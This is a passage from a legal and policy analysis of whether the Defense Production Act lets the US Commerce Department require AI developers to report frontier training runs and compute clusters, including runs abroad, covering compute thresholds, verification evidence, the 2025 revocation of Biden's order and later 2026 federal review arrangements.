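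The attorneys general went further and alleged bad faith. In a letter quoted by Fox News, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressing them to suit the administration's views. Courts rarely accept claims of pretext, but the Commerce Department had recently lost such a case. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the department had the power to ask about citizenship in the census, but set the question aside because its stated reason was "contrived". A challenger to the AI rule could have cited officials' statements about safety as evidence that the defence reasons were also contrived.

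The comparison with the census case is limited. There, the evidence showed that the department had decided to add the question first and then looked for another agency to request it. BIS's reasons were at least plausible on their face. An unsafe model is a problem for the military as well as for the public, and an agency may be concerned about both.

### What if courts no longer defer?

In June 2024, less than three months before BIS published its proposal, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court overruled the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, so BIS could no longer have won just by showing that a continuing programme of reports was one reasonable meaning of "industry studies".

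*Loper Bright* would have harmed BIS less than it harmed agencies with vaguer statutes. The Court recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as a word that leaves flexibility. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A court would still have decided the limits of that discretion for itself, but within them it would have given great weight to the president's choice of what to ask.

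Mehra relies instead on the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for a climate rule of great economic and political significance. The Defense Production Act has no provision on reports about AI models, and Mehra sees the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign that Congress had yet to address the issue.

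The economic part of the argument is weak. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year, which would cost $2.5 million at $500 an hour. Mehra gives no figure of her own. She suggests that compliance could delay products, but the rule imposed no waiting period. Her point about political importance is stronger, since AI regulation is plainly contested. But the number of bills in state legislatures is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950 or 2003, and section 705 doesn't name any other industry either. If the doctrine required Congress to list each industry, BIS could hardly run surveys at all.

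Mehra also wants a clear connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purposes of the statute he relies on. She takes the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court rejected President Clinton's order penalising federal contractors for permanently replacing striking workers. The court found that the order amounted to regulation that conflicted with federal labour law. No such conflict existed here, so the case would have helped a challenger mainly by showing that judges will look past an order's stated basis to its effect.

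### Why no court ruled

No court decided whether section 705 authorized the AI reports. The reporting rule was not finalized, so companies could not challenge it, and no company that received the January 2024 survey is known to have sued over the survey.

Bullock thought in October 2024 that a lawsuit was unlikely even if BIS finished the rule. The developers that had to report would probably have brought it, and those that commented did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked only for fewer reports. Developers may have held back for practical reasons, since they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and wanted good relations with the government. The lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that the Act was a sound legal basis.

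Bullock was confident that such reports were "here to stay", but acknowledged that this depended on the next administration keeping them. He also thought that Congress would ideally pass a law explicitly authorising such a system. That would have been the sounder basis, because it would have removed most of the arguments above and let Congress write rules suited to AI, including larger penalties and a definite list of questions.

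### Compelling answers and compelling production

The best-known dispute about the Act and AI concerned a different power. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to allow certain military uses of its Claude models. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, says the disputed uses were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Raul is a lawyer who signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

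The Pentagon was threatening to compel Anthropic to supply its product, which falls under Title I. Title I lets the government make a company fill an order, whereas section 705 requires a developer to answer questions but leaves it in control of its models and its choice of customers. It is much less clear that Title I can force a developer to remove restrictions from a model or train a new version against its will, because a priority order ordinarily concerns something the company already sells. A court could uphold the BIS reporting requirement and still reject such an order.

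By late March the government had instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to stop federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. The lawsuit could not settle the meaning of section 705.

The connection between the two powers should worry a developer. Officials may use section 705 to collect whatever they need to administer the Act, including Title I. BIS wanted defence manufacturers to have access to the models, and a report on what a model can do and who holds its weights would help an official draft an order to supply it. The secrecy provision would not clearly prevent that use, since it restricts disclosure.

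### Surveys after the AI rule

BIS kept using section 705 after the 2023 order was revoked. Its 2025 Federal Register notice sought to extend the survey programme and described answers as mandatory.

In November 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and BIS began surveying roughly 500 companies involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The department wanted to know why certifying printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow. It said it was acting under section 705, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), a news report based on the department's release. The questions cover capital spending, machine use, software, and supplies of metal powder and other materials, as the trade site 3DPrint.com reported in *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*.

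This is the traditional kind of survey, which covers a named industry and a defined problem and is meant to guide purchasing and investment. BIS could send AI developers a similar one without a new executive order, because its survey power never came from Biden's order. If it asked where each company trains its models and on whose machines, it could learn about clusters abroad without first settling whether a permanent reporting duty applies there.

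## How much do US developers train abroad, and what would reports have shown?

A survey of that kind in November 2026 would probably have found that US developers did most of their frontier training in the United States. Companies had announced very large foreign clusters for them, but the biggest were still under construction. A reporting duty that covered training abroad would have revealed little in 2025, but it would have mattered more from 2027 if the builders keep to their plans.

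### Where the computing power is

Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% or so is the most that US developers could have been using in other countries. They were probably using much less, because Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers.

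Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure includes chips they keep in other countries, so it doesn't measure how much computing power is located in the United States.

The five largest of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. A slightly older edition of Epoch AI's overview ranked DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Malaysia, fifth by electrical power, at 473 megawatts. The overview does not link that site to a US developer.

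### Foreign sites with American users

The table shows the foreign sites with the clearest links to US AI companies. The figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, and from a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data on the website Globaia. The power figures cover only the computing equipment.

| Site | Status | Power | Equivalent in H100 chips | Chip owner | US user |
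|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | Running since about July 2025 | 42 MW | 51,000 | CoreWeave (US) | OpenAI ("speculative") |
| Narvik, northern Norway | Not yet running in August 2026, expected by the end of the year | 92 MW | 265,000 | Nscale (UK), likely | Microsoft, likely |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi, first buildings | Under construction, expected in December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | G42 (UAE), likely | OpenAI |
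| Stargate UAE, full site | Expected around January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2 million | G42 (UAE), likely | OpenAI |

Only the CoreWeave site was running, and its link to OpenAI is a guess. It has about a thirtieth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Its 20,096 Nvidia B200 chips can perform almost exactly 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and half as many on 16-bit numbers. The 2024 proposed rule set its reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second, so BIS's choice of number format could have decided whether CoreWeave had to report the cluster. A developer running the whole cluster at 34% of its 16-bit speed would need about 68 days to reach 10^26 operations.

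The first buildings in Abu Dhabi would need about two weeks. Epoch AI's December date is a projection based on satellite images, the latest from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly finished. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) gave a similar schedule, with the first fifth of the site opening in 2026. The full site also depends on G42 and Oracle getting US permission to import the chips.

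These schedules don't show whether the data centres will train models or run finished ones for users, and the building looks the same from above in either case. OpenAI's announced plans for Norway sounded more like running finished models. According to TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway*, OpenAI proposed to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority and to offer spare capacity to users in the UK, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. The Decoder reported that G42 would pay for the Abu Dhabi site and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, an arrangement that would suit either purpose.

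Other large projects are further from completion or have no known link to a US developer. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters, compiled in 2025, includes a site of up to 500 megawatts for the Saudi company Humain, a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia whose first phase was due in 2028, and a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries planned in the Indian state of Gujarat for 2027. The expected users of the Indian site were Reliance's own telecoms business and cloud customers. A US developer could become a cloud customer there, but the announcement of a data centre is poor evidence that one will.

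By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running at about 600 megawatts in April 2026, and six more US sites in the Stargate programme were under construction, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

There seems to be no public record of a US developer doing a frontier training run abroad. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because developers don't usually publish where a run takes place, and a company with data centres in several countries could move one without outsiders noticing. Smaller runs and fine-tuning abroad would be even harder to detect.

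### How many models exceed 10^26 operations?

No publicly known model had passed the threshold when BIS proposed its rule. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

By the middle of that year Epoch AI had identified 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. It put only two of them above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI considered the Grok-3 estimate fairly precise but labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, because the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It had no estimate for eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mid-2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

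The publicly known models above the threshold are therefore two from xAI and perhaps one from Anthropic, both US companies. The real number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed count since.

An official count under the BIS proposal would have included models that developers keep to themselves, which Epoch AI's count misses. Epoch AI also treats a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, whereas BIS counted fine-tuning as a training run. But a large developer may train several models a year, so 30 models need not mean 30 companies, and BIS's 2024 estimate of at most 15 reporting companies could still have been right.

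### What reports would have added

A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take, because it has to book the chips. Outsiders have to estimate the number, often from the finished model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large is enough to change whether Claude Opus 4 is estimated to be above the threshold. Its developer could have resolved the question with one line in a report to BIS.

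Reports might also have shown whether the largest runs are still growing. Training compute had been increasing about fourfold a year. If that had continued from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, about six times the estimate for Grok 4. Either growth slowed or developers stopped disclosing enough to show it, and a government would plan its defences very differently in each case.

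The reports would also have come earlier than any public information. Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments had until recently learned of new models when companies announced them or chose to tell officials in advance. Notice of planned runs would have been especially useful for models that companies never release, because these don't appear in public databases.

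Reports would have added less about where clusters are. A site of several hundred megawatts takes more than a year to build and is visible from space, and Epoch AI follows many of them at no cost to the government. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and sometimes by chance while looking for another. But its researchers told TechSpot that some facilities are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that estimates of capacity from cooling equipment can be off by as much as a factor of two.

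Even a complete map of clusters would not show how they are used. Epoch AI could only guess who was using the one running site in the table above. A developer could have reported to BIS which model it was training in Norway and how long the run would last, provided BIS asked for the location.

I expect foreign reports would have been most useful on security, which is hard to see from outside. When a US developer trains in a building that another company owns in another country, officials would want to know who can enter the machine rooms, who holds the encryption keys, and whether a copy of the weights stays behind when the lease ends. Satellite images can't show any of this, and an export licence for the chips deals with the hardware.

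These reports depend on developers telling the truth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported training compute or find runs that a company had left out.

### Is computing power the right trigger?

The Center for Data Innovation supported collecting data on the AI industry but objected to using computing power to decide who reports. It argued that a model trained with a lot of computing power could pose little danger, while a more efficient one below the threshold could pose much more. It wanted thresholds based on performance, updated as capabilities and risks changed. This would have matched draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, that recommended judging a model's risk by its capabilities.

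The Center cited a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere. Heim and Koessler had answered Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a few months before the Center wrote. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. But they defended it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with capability, is easy to calculate, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. An outsider such as a cloud provider can also check it without seeing the developer's code.

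Their most important point is that a developer can estimate how many operations a run will use before it starts, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. If BIS had replaced its threshold with a performance test, it would have lost notice of planned runs, which was the main purpose of the quarterly schedule.

The objection would be stronger if crossing the threshold had restricted the developer. Heim and Koessler thought that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a company must take. Under the BIS proposal, including a harmless model would only have meant some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the Center was right about that. BIS could have reduced the risk of missing one by also requiring reports on any model, whatever its size, that did well on certain dangerous-capability tests. Heim and Koessler also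 favoured combining compute with capability tests if compute became a worse guide to risk.

Later evidence suggests that this has begun to happen:

- **Smaller models.** Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 that gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. This supports the Center, but only partly, because the comparison is of parameters and not of training operations, and a benchmark score is not a measure of danger.
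- **Reasoning models.** These use extra computing power when they answer a question. For this reason Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores. If a model can gain ability after training, its training compute reveals less about what it can do.
- **Numbers.** Epoch AI's middle projection is 235 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and its low and high scenarios give 61 and 528. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

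Current hardware can also reach the threshold much sooner. If a single run used all of Colossus 2 at 34% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 operations in a little over two days, compared with 90 days in Heim and colleagues' 2024 estimate.

Steptoe noted that BIS expected to update its technical conditions over time, but it isn't obvious whether BIS should have raised or lowered them. Heim and Koessler gave reasons for both. Better algorithms let developers build a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings in smaller companies and that experience may show models at the old threshold are fairly safe. Leaving a reporting threshold unchanged for a few years seems to do little harm, as long as a handful of large companies train most of the models above it.

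### Checking one report against another

The developer, the cluster's owner and the cloud provider each hold records of the same training run. An official with all of these records could check them against one another with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a developer rents the whole CoreWeave site in Norway for 68 days and sends BIS no notice, because it puts its run at 6 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 reporting threshold. In that time the machines could have performed about 2.9 × 10^26 16-bit operations at full speed, or 10^26 at 34% utilisation. The developer's figure implies about 20% utilisation. That is possible, since utilisation varies a lot, but an official who knew the dates and the number of chips would have good reason to ask about it. Without the provider's records, the official would not know that there had been a run. The check also requires everyone to count operations in the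 same way, which is another reason for the common measurement guidance that CCIA requested.

The duties the government proposed in 2024 would not have given officials records of how American customers used a cluster. Belfield suggested filling this gap with regular, anonymised reports on how much the largest data centres are used, and later with inspections to check those reports. In one method he described, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run would answer late, but the auditor would learn nothing about the work.

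Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The developer's report and the cluster report would then come from different companies, and to give a false account, both companies would have to agree on it. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have filed both reports, so comparing them would have shown little.

Abroad, the comparison works only at the smallest site in the table. CoreWeave is a US company, so BIS could have received a cluster report from it and a training report from its customer, unless CoreWeave owned the machines through a foreign subsidiary. Nscale and G42 are foreign companies and had no duty to report. For a run at Narvik or Abu Dhabi, BIS would probably have had only the American developer's report, unless it treated Microsoft, OpenAI or Oracle as possessing the cluster.

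Officials would then have needed evidence that doesn't come from the owner. Ansari reviewed the options and found some usable already, each with a weakness:

| Evidence | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips used and for how long | Each provider sees only its own part, and developers that own their machines have no bills |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests | Nobody has tested it systematically against a customer trying to disguise a run |
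| Electricity use | That a large cluster is working hard | Climate models and other scientific computing can look similar, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms |
| Meters built into chips | The number of operations performed | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread |

Electricity use is the most practical of these for a foreign site, because a government might obtain it from the host country or estimate it from satellite images of the cooling equipment. It could show that the Abu Dhabi machines had been busy for two weeks, though not whether they were training a model or answering users' questions.

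IAPS recommended that BIS set up a voluntary channel through which companies' staff and third parties could report directly to the agency. Engineers at a foreign site whose employer had no duty to report could have used this channel, if they knew about it and were willing to take the risk.

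## What happened to the duties after January 2025?

BIS never used any of these checks, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order while the quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal. Section 705 lapsed for six weeks but is back in force, so BIS can still demand information from AI developers.

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 in Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he told three of his advisers to review everything the government had done under the 2023 order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Some papers mistakenly credit the revocation to the second order, an easy mistake to make because its opening paragraph says that it revokes existing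 AI policies.

The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Commerce Department. Companies had never had a continuing duty to report, because the 2023 order did not bind them directly and the rule that would have done so was not final. The only binding demand was the January 2024 survey, which BIS had issued under section 705 and its own survey regulations. Revoking the order did not cancel that survey, so a company that had ignored it could in theory still have owed an answer. BIS is unlikely to have pursued one for a policy the president had just abandoned, and there is no public sign that it did.

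### Did BIS withdraw the proposed rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left its rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), unfinished and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it (identification number 0694-AJ55, docket BIS-2024-0047). The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation.

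Federal agencies list their planned rules in the Unified Agenda. BIS still included the AI reporting rule in the spring 2025 edition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published that September. BIS placed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", which suggests it meant to go ahead.

That is probably a misreading. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) explains that the stage also covers rules on which an agency plans some "other final action", and a withdrawal would presumably count. The list also doesn't oblige an agency to do what it has announced. Export Compliance Daily marked the new entries in that edition, and the AI rule was not one of them, so BIS had probably carried it over from the Biden administration's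 list. On the other hand, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, counted two other export control proposals that the department withdrew in the same edition, so BIS could conveniently have dropped the AI rule then but didn't.

The record after that is thin. A February 2026 copy of FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on a private website that follows the Federal Register, lists only the proposal. This is weak evidence that BIS had not withdrawn it, because a withdrawal could have been published under a different docket number. BIS submitted its plans for the 2026 edition around 20 July, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* named three priorities for BIS in that edition: new export controls on AI technology, a process for copper tariffs, and looser controls on drones. The statement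 covers only the most important rules, so the AI reporting rule could still be on the full list.

BIS had little reason to hurry to withdraw its proposed reporting rule, because a proposal that never took effect binds nobody and companies gain nothing from its withdrawal. It was slow to rescind even a finished regulation, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026, long after announcing that it would not enforce it.

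### What became of the survey answers?

BIS has not published what it learned from the January 2024 survey or what it did with the answers. The last official account, a White House fact sheet from October 2024, contained no findings. The review under Executive Order 14179 covered the survey because it was an action taken under the 2023 order, but the White House does not seem to have announced any decision about the survey.

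The companies' answers are probably still in the Commerce Department's files, because federal agencies generally can't destroy records without approval from the National Archives. The secrecy provision in section 705 doesn't depend on the 2023 order, so the revocation gave BIS no new right to release what companies had told it in confidence.

The companies' answers would be of limited use to an official now. They described plans made by early 2024, before any publicly known model had taken 10^26 operations to train. The rule that would have required updates never took effect.

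### The cloud rule and the 2021 order

Trump's revocation removed the instruction behind only part of the cloud rule. The duty to identify foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. Executive Order 14148 cancelled Biden's actions but did not cancel that order, and Trump doesn't appear to have revoked it since. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the identity checks under the existing order. The reports on large training runs came from section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Commerce would probably need a new order to require them, because Executive Order 13984 does not mention AI training.

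The department has not finished the rule, and there is no clear record that it withdrew it. The spring 2025 agenda contained a proposal on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" that is easy to mistake for the January 2024 rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, that proposal concerned cloud services supplied by companies under the control of foreign adversaries, whereas the January 2024 rule concerned the foreign customers of American suppliers. Export Compliance Daily's list omits the January 2024 rule, but it also leaves out rules on which an agency expected to do nothing for at least a year, so the department may only have postponed this one.

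In November 2026, BIS returned to the problem of foreign customers and issued an export control. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced US chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will rent large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The National Law Review gives the threshold as 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. About 760 H100 chips would reach it. At 34% utilisation, they would perform some 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the number in the interim test for the cloud rule.

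Unlike the cloud rule, this control can affect the Norwegian operator in the earlier examples, because the operator needs American chips. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, so part of the cloud rule's approach survives as a condition of buying the hardware. But the licence requirement depends on the customer's links to the listed countries, so a Delaware company that trains its own model on the same Norwegian machines does not trigger it.

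### When section 705 expires

The president's order directed the use of a power that Congress had already granted. Like most of the Defense Production Act, that power has an expiry date. Congress has renewed the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

Only four provisions are permanent:

- section 104, which stops the president from imposing wage or price controls under the Act without Congress's approval;
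- section 707, which protects companies from liability when they comply with orders under the Act;
- section 708, which allows companies to cooperate under agreements that the government sponsors;
- section 721, which lets the president review foreign takeovers.

Section 705 is not among them, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

Congress let the Act lapse on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Public Law 119-37 revived it on 12 November and extended it to 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. Most recently, a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes that law as extending "a broad range of programs" without naming the Defense Production Act. Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of industrial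 3D printing in mid-November. They were still relying on section 705 for it, which is consistent with the December date.

By the start of December 2026, Congress did not appear to have extended the Act again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an article on laws expiring that month, forecast either a large year-end package or another short extension, possibly into January or March 2027.

A lapse would matter more to a quarterly reporting duty than to an occasional survey. If the rule had been in force, the Delaware company in the earlier example, which planned a run in April 2025, would have owed BIS a notice on 15 October, during the actual lapse. The company could have argued that it owed nothing that day, because the Act's expiry clause ends all of Title VII except three named sections, which do not include section 705.

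BIS would have pointed to section 705, which grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". This is probably the better argument, since those words would have no purpose if the power always ended with the rest of the Act. But refusing to report is a crime, and a judge may be reluctant to convict anyone on a disputed reading. The company could also have waited until 12 November and then sent the notice late.

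### What the pending bill would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688). The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. By 13 August, when the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) appeared, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The table shows what the House bill would do to section 705.

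| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Section number | 705 | 305 |
| Maximum fine for refusing to provide information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for disclosing confidential answers | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific limit | The president could not use the information collected to obtain it |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The higher fine for refusing might change little, because the general federal fines statute probably already allows at least as much, and fines for contempt of court would still be a greater risk to a large developer. The limit on personal information would hardly affect reports on training runs or clusters, though BIS would have to be careful if it asked who had access to a model's weights.

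Another change in H.R. 7688 could do more for a revived reporting duty. The bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the Act's definition of national defense. BIS would then have a firmer reason to ask for the results of tests of whether AI models could help make biological weapons, since it could argue that the results help the government prepare for an epidemic.

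The bill would also create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the committee that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would study how new technologies, with AI listed first, affect activities essential to national defence. Officials could cite such a study to justify a section 705 survey, but the bill does not require companies to report anything about AI.

H.R. 7688 would not settle whether reports can cover training abroad. It would renumber section 713 of the Act as section 312 without changing its substance. That section applies the Act to the United States, its territories and possessions, and the District of Columbia, and a company challenging a requirement to report on a foreign cluster would surely quote it. The section strengthens the presumption that the Act does not apply abroad, though BIS could still argue that a Delaware company answers its questions in the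 United States. For someone who would have to report from abroad, such as an American engineer in Paris, section 713 makes BIS's case close to hopeless.

### How a president could revive the duty

The Trump administration does not appear to have revived compulsory reports on training runs, but it has made other requests and demands of AI companies. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that his June 2026 order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In October the White House told AI companies that they had a duty to report and fix security incidents, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which mentions no specific penalty. If Trump or a successor wanted compulsory reports on training runs and clusters, the quickest method would be another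 survey. That would not need a new executive order, because President Obama's 2012 delegation still gives the Commerce Department the section 705 power, and the department lists the survey regulations among those that BIS administers.

Before sending a new survey, BIS would have to meet section 705's conditions on scope and existing data. In 2024 it sent its survey within 88 days of the president's order. A new survey could ask each company where it trains, who owns the machines and what its foreign subsidiaries are doing, none of which the 2024 draft clearly required. BIS would have to repeat the survey to keep the answers current.

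A standing quarterly duty would take more work:

1. Congress would have to keep the Act in force, since no court has decided how far the two-year provision goes.
2. The president would have to direct the Commerce Department to write the rule, or at least make clear that it did not conflict with the policy in Executive Order 14179.
3. BIS would have to put its own definition of a dual-use foundation model in the rule, because the 2024 proposal took its definition from the revoked order.
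4. BIS would have to publish a new proposal and take comments on it.

BIS could arguably still finish the rule it proposed in 2024, because no law sets a date on which a proposed rule expires. But BIS had presented the rule as a way of carrying out an order that has since been revoked, and the public comments described the industry as it was in 2024. A company could persuade a court that the public never had a fair chance to comment on BIS's new reasons for the rule. BIS would be safer proposing a new rule, which could also say whether renting a cluster counts as possession and whether a parent company must report for the companies it controls.

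BIS might also have to comply with Executive Order 14192, which requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. The order exempts national security rules, and a rule based on the Defense Production Act should qualify.

BIS took more than ten months to propose a rule after the 2023 order, so a president should expect a final rule to take well over a year. That rule would be harder to undo than the order was. If BIS had finished its rule before 20 January 2025, Trump could not have ended the reporting duty just by revoking the order. BIS would have had to repeal the rule through another rulemaking, though it could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime, as it did with the chip export rule.

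## What must a US developer that trains abroad report today?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to tell a government that it is planning or carrying out a large training run, at home or abroad. The closest requirement is the European Union's, which applies only to models that a company puts on the market there. Three US states require reports, but mostly when a developer releases a model or something goes wrong. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, which may be harder to refuse than they seem.

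One example illustrates all of these regimes. On 15 December 2026, the Delaware company from the earlier examples decides to carry out a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on a rented Norwegian cluster with a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second. The run starts on 1 February 2027 and ends on 18 March. The company uses the model internally, and on 1 June it starts selling access in the United States and the EU without publishing the weights. Its revenue is $2 billion a year. Under the 2024 proposed rule, it would have reported the run to BIS on 15 January.

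### A federal review before release

The main federal arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

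The test for a covered model is classified. It measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. The number of training operations doesn't matter, so the Delaware company cannot tell from its own plans whether its model will count. Where the company trains doesn't matter either. The order also bars using the framework to create a mandatory licence or permit.

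The order would allow early talks, since a developer may ask about models "under development", but in practice the government seems to want finished ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described a White House meeting in August at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to the framework. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). If the Delaware company takes part, the government gets its model around 2 May, more than six weeks after the training run in Norway ends.

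The administration did not publish the framework, so its other terms are known only from press reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government would hold submitted models in secure environments and log access to them, and the company's employees could make only limited use of them during the review. A developer that trained abroad would want to know whether these restrictions apply to a copy of the weights still on the Norwegian machines.

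In October the framework was still secret. One open question in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to any developer that also has to satisfy European regulators.

### How voluntary is the review?

Several critics say the review amounts to a licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

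OpenAI's own statement is good evidence that a government request delayed a release, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The think tank plausibly infers a threat from the treatment of Anthropic, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The complaint comes from the right as well as from Trump's opponents on the left. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up an "involuntary" approval regime. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) were more cautious, saying participation might be close to mandatory in practice because a company that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

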